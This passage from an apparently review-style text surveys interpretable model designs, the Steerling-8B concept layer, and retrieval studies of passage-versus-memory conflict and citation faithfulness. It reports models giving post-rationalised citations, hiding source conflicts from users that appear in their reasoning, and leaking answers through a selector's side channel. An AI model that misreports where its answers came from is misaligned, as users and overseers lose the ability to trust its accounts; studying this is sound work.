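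Fixed parameters can also mislead. Janssen and Yang (2026), in *Beware of complexity bias*, studied a water-balance model with 15 parameters and no network. Its snow module runs only when it is cold enough or snow is already on the ground, and several parameters matter only then. Fitting the model to river data may raise the temperature below which precipitation counts as snow, because those parameters can then help fit random noise. This bias distorted the estimates in tests on artificial data, where Janssen and Yang knew the true parameters.

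Measuring more of the basin would help decide between explanations but may not improve the forecast. Janssen and Yang cite five studies that fitted models to snow cover or soil moisture as well as river flow. In all five, predictions of unseen flow stayed about the same or got worse. A forecaster who cares only about the river therefore has little reason to pay for the additional measurements.

### Choosing which rule applies

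A network can also control a component by choosing among fixed rules. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns a short rulebook. One network predicts concepts from a photograph, another picks a rule, and the program applies that rule to the concepts. A rule for "apple" might require that the object be red and not square, and ignore whether it is on a table. Anyone can read the whole rulebook before the model is used.

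In the extreme case, the rulebook contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". Both rules are clear and the program applies them correctly, but the network makes the entire decision by picking which one to use.

The actual model cannot express "always no" as a single rule, because each rule is a list of concepts that must be present or absent. But three rules achieve the same effect:

| Answer the network favours | Predicted concepts | Rule it picks | Result |
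|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | no conditions | yes |
| No | at least one absent | all must be present | no |
| No | all present | all must be absent | no |

Debot and colleagues use this construction to prove that their model can match any ordinary yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. They acknowledge that the network's choice would then be merely "a proxy for y", where *y* is the answer.

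To discourage this, they reward the model in training when the chosen rule resembles the concepts in the example. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if the rule describes it correctly, 0.5 if the rule ignores it and 0 if the rule contradicts it. With three concepts, a rule that describes all of them correctly scores 1, while the rule without conditions scores 0.5³, or 0.125. The reward applies only to examples whose correct answer is yes. When the answer is no, the network may pick any rule the example doesn't satisfy, so the displayed rule does little to explain the answer.

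The network's choice of rule can still add information that the concepts lack. Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from a digit-addition task. Their model got 94.65% of the sums right, while the best model restricted to the remaining concepts got 77.63%. Much of that difference must have come through the network's choice of rule, since the rules refer only to the remaining concepts.

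Debot and Marra, who count this choice as a side channel, later measured how much the model depended on it. On digit addition with all the concepts available, the model could be accurate or independent of the network's choice, but not both. Changing how the model learned its rules gave nearly perfect results on both measures.

### What a readable rulebook can still guarantee

A rulebook can support guarantees even if nobody understands how the network chooses from it. Suppose "yes" means a car may go, and every rule for answering "yes" requires the symbol "pedestrian" to be absent. The car will never go while that symbol is present, whichever rule the network picks. Debot and colleagues verified a property of this kind in a model that classified celebrity photographs. The model could never answer "wavy hair" for someone it had labelled bald.

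The guarantee applies only to yes answers, so the system can still answer no when a rule is satisfied. Suppose instead that "yes" means the car must stop, and the two rules are "there is a pedestrian" and "there is a red light". If a pedestrian crosses where there is no red light, the network could pick the red-light rule, which isn't satisfied, and the car would not stop. A yes is possible when any rule is satisfied, but guaranteed only when they all are. Designers who want a guarantee should therefore let "yes" stand for the action that needs permission.

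A similar check works for single cases. Someone can apply every rule in the rulebook to the predicted concepts, and if all the rules give the same answer, the network's choice of rule did not affect it. If the answers differ, the explanation is incomplete without the reason for the network's choice.

None of these checks is available when a network writes a new rule for each case. The Deep Concept Reasoner works this way, and *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) presents it as giving "a totally interpretable decision". With such rules, the network can produce any answer from a single concept. If an object is red, the rule "apple if red" gives yes and the rule "apple if not red" gives no. Either rule shows how the program got its answer from the concept, but not why the network wrote that rule instead of the opposite one.

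### Choosing what a second model may read

In a select-then-predict model, one network (the selector) picks a few words from a text, and a second network (the predictor) receives only those words. The selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can reveal the answer to the predictor even if the words themselves give no evidence for it. The selected words can therefore be an incomplete account of the evidence, even though they are the predictor's only input.

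Suppose 1,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, all contain the words "plot" and "acting". The selector picks "plot" from every favourable review and "acting" from every unfavourable one. Neither word indicates a film's quality, so a predictor that received one at random would be right about half the time. With this selector, it can be right every time. This resembles leakage in concept scores, except that the extra information is in the selector's choice of word.

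Replacing the selected word "plot" with "acting" would not expose the code, because the predictor's answer changes from favourable to unfavourable, as it would if the word were the reason. Editing the review is more revealing. If someone rewrites a favourable review as a harsh one but keeps its sentence about the plot, the selector will switch to "acting" and the answer will change, even though the word that supposedly explained the favourable answer is still in the review.

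*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) identified this danger while trying to improve such models. Its selector first predicts the answer from the full text, then uses that prediction to choose words. The paper points out that this worsens the problem, because an accurate selector only has to encode its prediction in the selection. To counter this, it adds a third network that predicts the answer from the words left out, and trains the selector to make those predictions inaccurate. If the selector picked only "plot" and left out "superb" and "moving", the third network would predict the answer correctly and the selector would incur a penalty.

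This pushes the real evidence into the selection, where a reader can see it, but does not ensure that the predictor relies on that evidence. For example, a selector could pick "superb" and "moving" and add "plot" as a signal, and the predictor could use only "plot".

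## Steerling-8B, a language model built around a concept layer

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters. It writes text on any subject, whereas most concept models choose from a fixed list of answers, such as bird species. Its concept layer has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues describe it in the paper that also gives the company's definition of inherent interpretability. They say that earlier language models designed to be interpretable were much smaller and had far fewer concepts.

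The model starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning where it is most confident rather than working from left to right. It learned to do this by restoring hidden words in about 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

There was too much text to label by hand, so a language model first attached short tags to 44 million passages. A program then grouped the tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. Each remaining group became a named concept, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Finally, a smaller network learned to assign the concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. The concept layer learned from these labels, so errors in the labels can affect what it learned. A language model rated a sample of the labels for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The average was 2.94.

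### A sum that is always exact

The layer sits between the main network, a transformer with 32 layers, and the final step that gives every possible word a score.

1. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state *h*. An ordinary language model would calculate the word scores directly from this list.
2. A small network estimates how likely each known (labelled) concept is to apply at that position. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The program multiplies each list by its concept's probability and adds up the results to get the known part, *k*.
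3. A second small network does the same for the unknown (unlabelled) concepts, which gives the unknown part, *u*.
4. Whatever is left of the hidden state is the residual, *ε*.

The hidden state is therefore *h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*. Each word *y* also has a list of 4,096 numbers, *W*_y, and its score is

ℓ_y = *k*·*W*_y + *u*·*W*_y + *ε*·*W*_y

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. In the finished model, only the 32 most probable known concepts and the 128 most probable unknown ones take part at each position.

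An invented example with lists of only two numbers shows how this works. The hidden state is (5, 3) and the list for the word "goal" is (1, 1), so the word's score is 8:

| Part | List | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "sports" | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Unknown concepts | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Total | (5, 3) | 8 |

The sum is exact because the residual makes up any difference. If the layer had mistaken the subject for cookery and the known part were (0, 1), the residual would be (2, 0). The contributions would then be 1, 5 and 2, which still add up to 8. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the program removing the concept information to obtain the residual, then adding that information back. When the finished model runs normally, the layer passes on the hidden state unchanged.

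An engineer could attach such a layer to any language model and get an exact sum, even if the labels were meaningless. Steerling-8B differs in how it was trained. One penalty pushes the known concepts to match the labels, another pushes the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also switches off part of the residual at random so that the model relies on it less.

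The sum doesn't explain how the transformer computed the hidden state. The concept layer has only about 4% of the model's parameters, and most of the rest are in the transformer. An explanation that attributes "goal" to "sports" therefore leaves out how the model classified the text as being about sports. Guide Labs also provides a method that estimates which words of the prompt mattered, by gradually turning a blank into each word and tracking the effect on the score. The method can identify the word "striker", for example, but not the steps that led from that word to the concept.

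### What the contribution measure hides

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate how much of a word's score comes from the concept layer:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

On text the model had not seen in training, the average was 0.876. The invented example gives almost the same figure, 7/8 or 0.875, although its only named concept supplies a quarter of the score. The paper's text and tables do not divide the 0.876 between known and unknown concepts. The February announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a figure of over 84%, which also combines the two. Since the program calculates the two parts separately for every word, reporting the split should take little extra work.

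People can name some unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists several with an apparent meaning, including British spelling, numbers written out as words and broken characters. Naming them could increase the share of concepts that people can understand, but each name is a guess about what the concept does and needs testing.

Even a large share for the known concepts might not explain why the model chose one word over another. Suppose it is writing a biography and has to fill in a year of birth:

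| Word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 1932 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The contribution measure for "1923" is again 0.875, but the whole difference between the two years comes from the residual. Most of the labelled concepts are topics, and a topic such as "biography" can make years more likely in general without favouring the right one. The measure can also be high when large concept contributions mostly cancel out. If concepts contribute 6 and −5 and the residual contributes 1, half of the total of 2 comes from the residual, yet the measure is 0.92.

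### Removing the residual

The original design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only the known and unknown parts to the final step, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. The concept contribution of such a model is always 1, whatever its concepts mean.

Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in test models with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a short text, accuracy was about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's improvement over guessing. They kept the residual for that reason. They also stored the unknown concepts in a compressed form about 15 times smaller, which lowered concept contribution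 from about 0.90 to 0.80 in the test models.

The February announcement reports that removing the residual from the finished model had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. The HellaSwag result, which seems to conflict with this, came from a smaller model trained without a residual. The finished model may have been less affected because training had already switched off parts of its residual. Removing the residual resembles the bottleneck mode of Debot and Marra, except that it leaves the unknown concepts in place. Switching those off as well would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone. Outsiders could try this on the released model, but they can't easily repeat the training experiments because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

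### Do the labels fit?

The paper's main evidence about meaning is a concept alignment score of 3.77 out of 5. A language model rated how well the words that each concept makes most likely match the concept's name, for a sample of known concepts. A 3 means that many words are off topic, and a 4 means that most fit. The score measures how a concept affects the output, but not whether it becomes active in the right passages.

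Madsen and colleagues address that question with the concept loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions of the labels. The value of 0.002 looks excellent but means little, because nearly all the concepts are absent from any one passage. In the evaluation of the labelling network, each passage had about eight labels. If the same holds here, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of *p* = 8/33,732 would have a loss of

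−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.0022

The AUC of 96.2% in the February announcement is much better evidence that the model can detect whether a concept is present. But the labelling network produced the labels, so the model may also have learned that network's mistakes.

These figures don't rule out leakage, because the known concepts enter the sum as soft scores. To limit leakage, training replaced the model's predictions with the labels every time at first, and later half the time. In a test that stopped the replacement altogether, alignment stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when replacement continued half the time. The last stage of training phased out the replacement, since no labels are available in ordinary use, and alignment stayed high. But alignment depends on the words a concept favours, so it would not show whether the concept's probability carries extra information.

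A concept's label can leave out part of what the concept does, as one of the makers' own examples shows. When they subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the word scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept had been lowering those words' scores, an effect its name doesn't suggest. To remedy this, the makers subtracted only a concept's positive contributions when suppressing it. This improves the text, but the concept still lowers the scores of unrelated words whenever it is active.

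### Known and unknown concepts that overlap

The split between known and unknown concepts is informative only if the two contain different information. Otherwise, many different splits could produce the same prediction, as with the coefficients in semi-structured networks.

Madsen and colleagues track this with an independence loss, which is zero when the two parts have no linear relationship. The loss stayed low for most of pretraining, the long first stage of training, then rose sharply in the final third to about 2.7. They attribute the rise to two changes that coincided: training was hiding most of the words by then, and the model was relying more on its own predictions of the concepts.

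For the second stage, called mid-training, they went back to hiding words at evenly varied rates and added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual. The loss fell from 1.907 at the end of pretraining to 1.546, but rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions. Concept contribution and alignment improved slightly in that last stage, to 0.893 and 3.81, so neither measure reflects the overlap. The developers suspect that concepts behave differently in conversations, where a question and its answer may have little in common.

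### Benchmarks and scale

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% after mid-training, about 10% lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. It beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but scored almost 16 points below the best, OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, about a quarter below the average of its five competitors. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept layer because the models also differ in their training data. In smaller, otherwise similar models, Steerling-8B's makers found that the layer reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount.

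They also claim that interpretability improves with scale. All four of their measures improved as the test models grew, and they fitted curves to predict the values for Steerling-8B. One set of curves used only the amount of computation, and the other used model size and the amount of text separately. The table shows the curves for models of the same type as Steerling-8B.

| | Concept contribution | Concept alignment |
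|---|---|---|
| **Curve using computation** | | |
| Variation explained | 50% | 64% |
| Prediction for Steerling-8B | 0.915 | 3.87 |
| Limit for ever larger models | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| **Curve using size and text** | | |
| Variation explained | 88% | 93% |
| Prediction for Steerling-8B | 0.844 | 3.97 |
| Limit for ever larger models | 0.864 | 5.00 |
| **Measured in Steerling-8B** | 0.876 | 3.77 |

The predictions were fairly close, but the two curves diverge after that. The residual eventually becomes negligible on one curve but always accounts for about 14% of the total on the other. For the independence loss, the two predictions were 2.16 and 0.62, and the measured value was 1.55.

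The computation budgets for the test models with a concept layer differed by a factor of only about 30, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models. The results support the modest claim that these measures need not get worse in a larger model. They provide little evidence about a model many times the size of Steerling-8B, and none about the share of named concepts, which the fits do not include.

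### Changing a concept and steering the text

For a single word score, the control condition holds as it would for any additive formula, provided that the program keeps the old residual when someone changes a concept. If it recalculated the residual, the change would disappear. The effects of changing several concepts also add up. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* contrasts this with ordinary networks, where changing two internal directions at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects.

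The arithmetic covers only one step of writing. Once the model fills in a different word, the transformer processes the text again and may activate other concepts, which nobody can predict from the original sum.

To influence whole passages, the makers use another method, called steering. They add a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states inside the transformer, before the concept layer. The effect then passes through layers that nobody can read. They tested this on 72 random concepts, and a language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

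| | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, and when others did, the text got worse. The model had never encountered such changes in training, so the tests failed the makers' validity condition. The makers therefore added four short phases during mid-training that used text with concept labels for individual words. These phases rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for using words that express it. Steering improved, but its combined score of 1.148 was still slightly below the 1.156 that a simple description in the prompt had achieved before mid-training.

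### An outside test on patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct medical errors. Steerling-8B had to recognise emergencies and other hazards from descriptions of patients. Of 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor, it caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting, which switched these concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught before. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

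Steerling-8B's concept layer uses 32 of its 33,732 concepts by design. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 concepts, close to the intended 32. They cite this figure as part of their evidence that the concepts contribute very little to the model's internal state, but it does not support that conclusion.

The results may mostly reflect chance. Across all 400 cases, the model caught 35% of the hazards and raised a false alarm in 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell hazardous cases from harmless ones. If a model flagged 36% of cases at random, a second attempt would correct about 36% of its misses and lose about 64% of its catches. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the catches. The researchers sampled the original answers with some randomness, and they mention turning it off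 only in tests of another model. The version that Guide Labs had released in February was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The experiment is good evidence that editing concepts did not fix a model that was bad at the task, but much weaker evidence about a model that is good at it.

### A few concepts or thousands

Sun and colleagues took a narrower approach in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). They had ChatGPT list concepts for particular collections of text, such as film reviews and news articles. The concepts for news included world affairs, sport, business and technology. Basu and colleagues credit this work with more than 33,000 medical concepts. They appear to have confused it with Steerling-8B, and only about 8% of that model's concepts concern medicine. Madsen and colleagues consider Sun and colleagues' labels high-quality but far too narrow for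 a general language model.

Other designs have no list of concept names. Backpack language models, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues in 2023, give each word several lists of numbers that represent its different senses. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. In both designs, a person has to look at examples to work out what a sense or prototype represents.

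A short list of topics is easier to use, because a person can learn what each one means and check it on a few articles. But four news topics can't account for much of what a model writes about a birth date or a recipe. Steerling-8B uses far more concepts, with up to 160 concept contributions for each word. Guide Labs makes these contributions easier to read by adding them up over a passage and ranking the concepts. A reader who sees "sports" ranked first still needs to know its share of the total, since the largest of 160 contributions could be half of the score or a twentieth of it.

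## Retrieved passages, model memory and citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, the transparent component is a text that anyone can read. Its sentences have their ordinary meaning, so the meaning condition is usually met. Coverage and control are harder to satisfy because every answer can also draw on the model's parametric memory, which the reader can't see. Steerling-8B divides each word's score into parts, but an ordinary language model doesn't, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which source an answer came from.

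### How passage and memory compete

The most direct experiment makes the passage and the model's memory disagree. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) paired each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, with a sentence giving a false answer. Five models answered each question twice, once seeing only the sentence and the question, and once after first giving their own answer. A further test on 100 of the questions added an instruction telling the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models repeated the false answer.

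| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column may understate the effect of memory once a passage is present. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to contradict the false sentence. The third of the questions with the best-known subjects is a fairer test. On those, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time, but only about 71% of the time if they had answered first. The instruction made the largest difference, taking the three commercial models from nearly always repeating the same false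 sentence to rarely doing so.

Measurements inside two small models also suggest that they rely strongly on the passage. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) disturbed the subject's name in a question. They then restored the model's internal state at one word at a time and measured how much this helped recover the answer. Without a passage, restoring the state at the end of the name had a large effect, which suggests the model was recalling facts about the subject. With a passage, the effect shrank about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, and the models seemed to copy the answer from the passage instead. GPT-4 wrote these passages, so real search results may not have the same effect.

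Other studies find that models often follow their memory instead of the passage. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions whose correct answer was the one in the passage. Accuracy fell by 9.7% to 29.9% when the passage contradicted what the models had learned. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a drop from 71% to 56% for Qwen3-8B when names in the passages were replaced with others of the same type.

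How the experimenters write the false passage may explain much of the disagreement. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models still answered from memory about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages written from scratch, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata points out that a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original, which could make the model less likely to follow it. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test both kinds of passage on the same questions.

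The model probably has no fixed internal boundary between the passage and its memory either. Some researchers have identified attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) that favour either the passage or memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. Someone who sees only the question, the passage and the answer therefore can't assume that the answer came from the passage.

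### When a model should override a passage

A model should sometimes override a retrieved passage, such as when a web page contains a misprint or a deliberate falsehood and the model has learned the correct information. But if a shop has just changed its prices, or a court has overturned an earlier ruling, the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. In both situations a document contradicts what the model learned, which makes them hard for the model to tell apart.

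Forcing models to follow the passage creates new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model answered from memory and how often it used the passage instead but took the wrong fact from it. They compared an ordinary system with one prompted to trust the passage and one that further raised the probability of words the passage made more likely.

| | Kept to memory | Took the wrong fact | Sum |
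|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSiQue questions** | | | |
| Ordinary system | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| Prompt to trust the passage | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Changed word probabilities | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| **SQuAD questions** | | | |
| Ordinary system | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| Prompt to trust the passage | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Changed word probabilities | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Changing the word probabilities made the models follow their input more closely but lowered their overall accuracy. The prompt helped on one set of questions but made almost no difference on the other.

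For explanation, whether the answer reveals a disagreement between sources matters more than which source it follows. From an answer such as "the passage gives 1987, but I believe the correct year is 1978", the reader can tell that memory played a part. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reveal such disagreements. The study used false documents about health, economics and psychology, written to contradict facts that all five tested models reliably recalled. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On multiple-choice questions based on these documents, the models chose the false answer more often than not, and across all the question sets only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant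 for the user, so users sometimes weren't told about a conflict that appeared in the reasoning.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. Nearly all the responses flagged the obviously implausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones, whose errors a reader was least likely to notice.

Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that an operator can make commercial models favour one source by adding a sentence to the prompt, which could be useful when the operator's documents are newer than the model. That sentence would not help a reader find out which source the model relied on for a particular answer.

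### Correct and faithful citations

Citations are supposed to give the reader that information. As in the Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues separate whether the cited passage supports the statement from whether it helped produce it, which gives four possibilities:

| | The passage helped produce the statement | It had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the statement** | Correct and faithful | Correct but post-rationalised |
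| **It does not support the statement** | Incorrect, though the model used it | Incorrect and unused |

A post-rationalised citation supports a claim that came from somewhere other than the cited source, usually the model's memory. Systems that write the whole answer before searching for sources produce only such citations. Systems that write the answer and its citations together, with the retrieved passages in the prompt, could produce faithful citations, but their design doesn't guarantee it.

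Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or rely on another source. If someone adds an irrelevant passage, the citation should stay the same.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test in what seems to be the first measurement of post-rationalised citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. After the model had answered a question, they copied a cited phrase of two to four tokens from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a randomly chosen passage, and asked again. The model cited the random passage in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% when they added the phrase to a passage that the model had judged relevant but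 not cited, and 55% when they added it to one that the model had cited for something else.

These figures do not show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control when they reproduced the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

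The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which looks alarming. Without them it did so every time, because the experimenters had chosen passages it was already citing. Some of the 55% for Command R+ may have the same cause. For passages the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, since removing the planted words restores the original prompt and with it the original answer. The results for those passages were:

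| Questions | Source of the passages | Citations that moved to the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but the three Wikipedia sets combined give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. More importantly, the figure measures how often four planted words can move a citation. Nobody plants words in ordinary use, so the share of unfaithful citations in undisturbed answers could be higher or lower. The test does show that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage that has nothing to do with the answer. It doesn't show where the answer came from, since the model could have read "Heath Ledger" in the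 Ledger article, remembered it from training, or both.

Khan and Bhuyan mention another reading of their results. The prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words of the claim after they were planted there. By citing the summary, the model could have been following the instruction carelessly rather than giving a false account of where its answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often each reading fits.

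They also tested whether models cite more faithfully after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Developers had trained three search agents this way from the same Qwen model. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, did not differ measurably from the original model on any set of questions. The third, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to search for themselves. The result makes sense because an agent earns the full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage.

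### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citations inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a single document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", followed by a simple question, such as what Uganda's capital is. They then repeated each question with an irrelevant document. After writing the answer, the model either opened a bracket to start a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its tendency to cite by the difference between its scores for these two symbols.

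To locate the decision, they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and calculated

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the preference for citing in that run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the irrelevant run raises the preference to 1, the score is 3/6, so the component restores half of the difference.

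The results suggest that the model mainly checks whether the question and the document mention the same thing. Early layers process the word "Uganda" in the document and pass a marker to the same word in the question. Although the question's text is identical in both runs, copying the activity at that word alone from one run to the other restored or destroyed the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disabling one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head could produce a citation.

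Van Dort and Heuss found that activity at the answer word was not among the most decisive factors in the decision to cite, although a faithful citation should depend heavily on how the model arrived at "Kampala". Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. Weakening another set by 40% removed nine of 13 unjustified citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

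They infer that citing may run in parallel with answering. The evidence fits this, but they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would cite a sentence about Uganda's coffee exports when asked for Uganda's capital, which would be the clearest sign of a crude match. The account applies only to one model and very short documents. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

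### Changing a fact in every passage

The most informative experiment uses the other test, altering the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call their method counterfactual value substitution:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
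3. It replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again.

If the new answer contains the false number, it came from the passages, but the original number must have come from memory, since it is no longer in the prompt. When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model followed them and wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still wrote 1977, and cited three of the passages for the sentence.

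The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each. The percentages refer to decided claims, where the answer clearly followed one source:

| Model (parameters) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 |
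| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 |

Most claims followed the retrieved passages, consistent with the studies that find models rely on them heavily. Larger models tended to draw a greater share of their claims from memory, presumably because they have memorized more, although the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models hardly differed. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's share from memory was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

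In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation where a claim came from. The program had removed the number in question from all the cited passages.

The size of the change also affected the rate:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
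|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard setting) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to reject a date that is 150 years off, so Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest change as the best guide to ordinary behaviour. They also found that adding examples of cited answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

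### What value substitution can and cannot establish

Value substitution directly tests the control condition, but it is less conclusive about the source of the original answer, when the passages and the model's memory agreed. If the model still answers 1977 after the substitution, its memory was enough to produce the year, but the original answer may have come from the passage. If the model switches to 1952, it might still have answered from memory when nothing contradicted it. When either source would have produced the same answer, the question of which one did may have no clear answer, but we can still test what happens when one of them changes.

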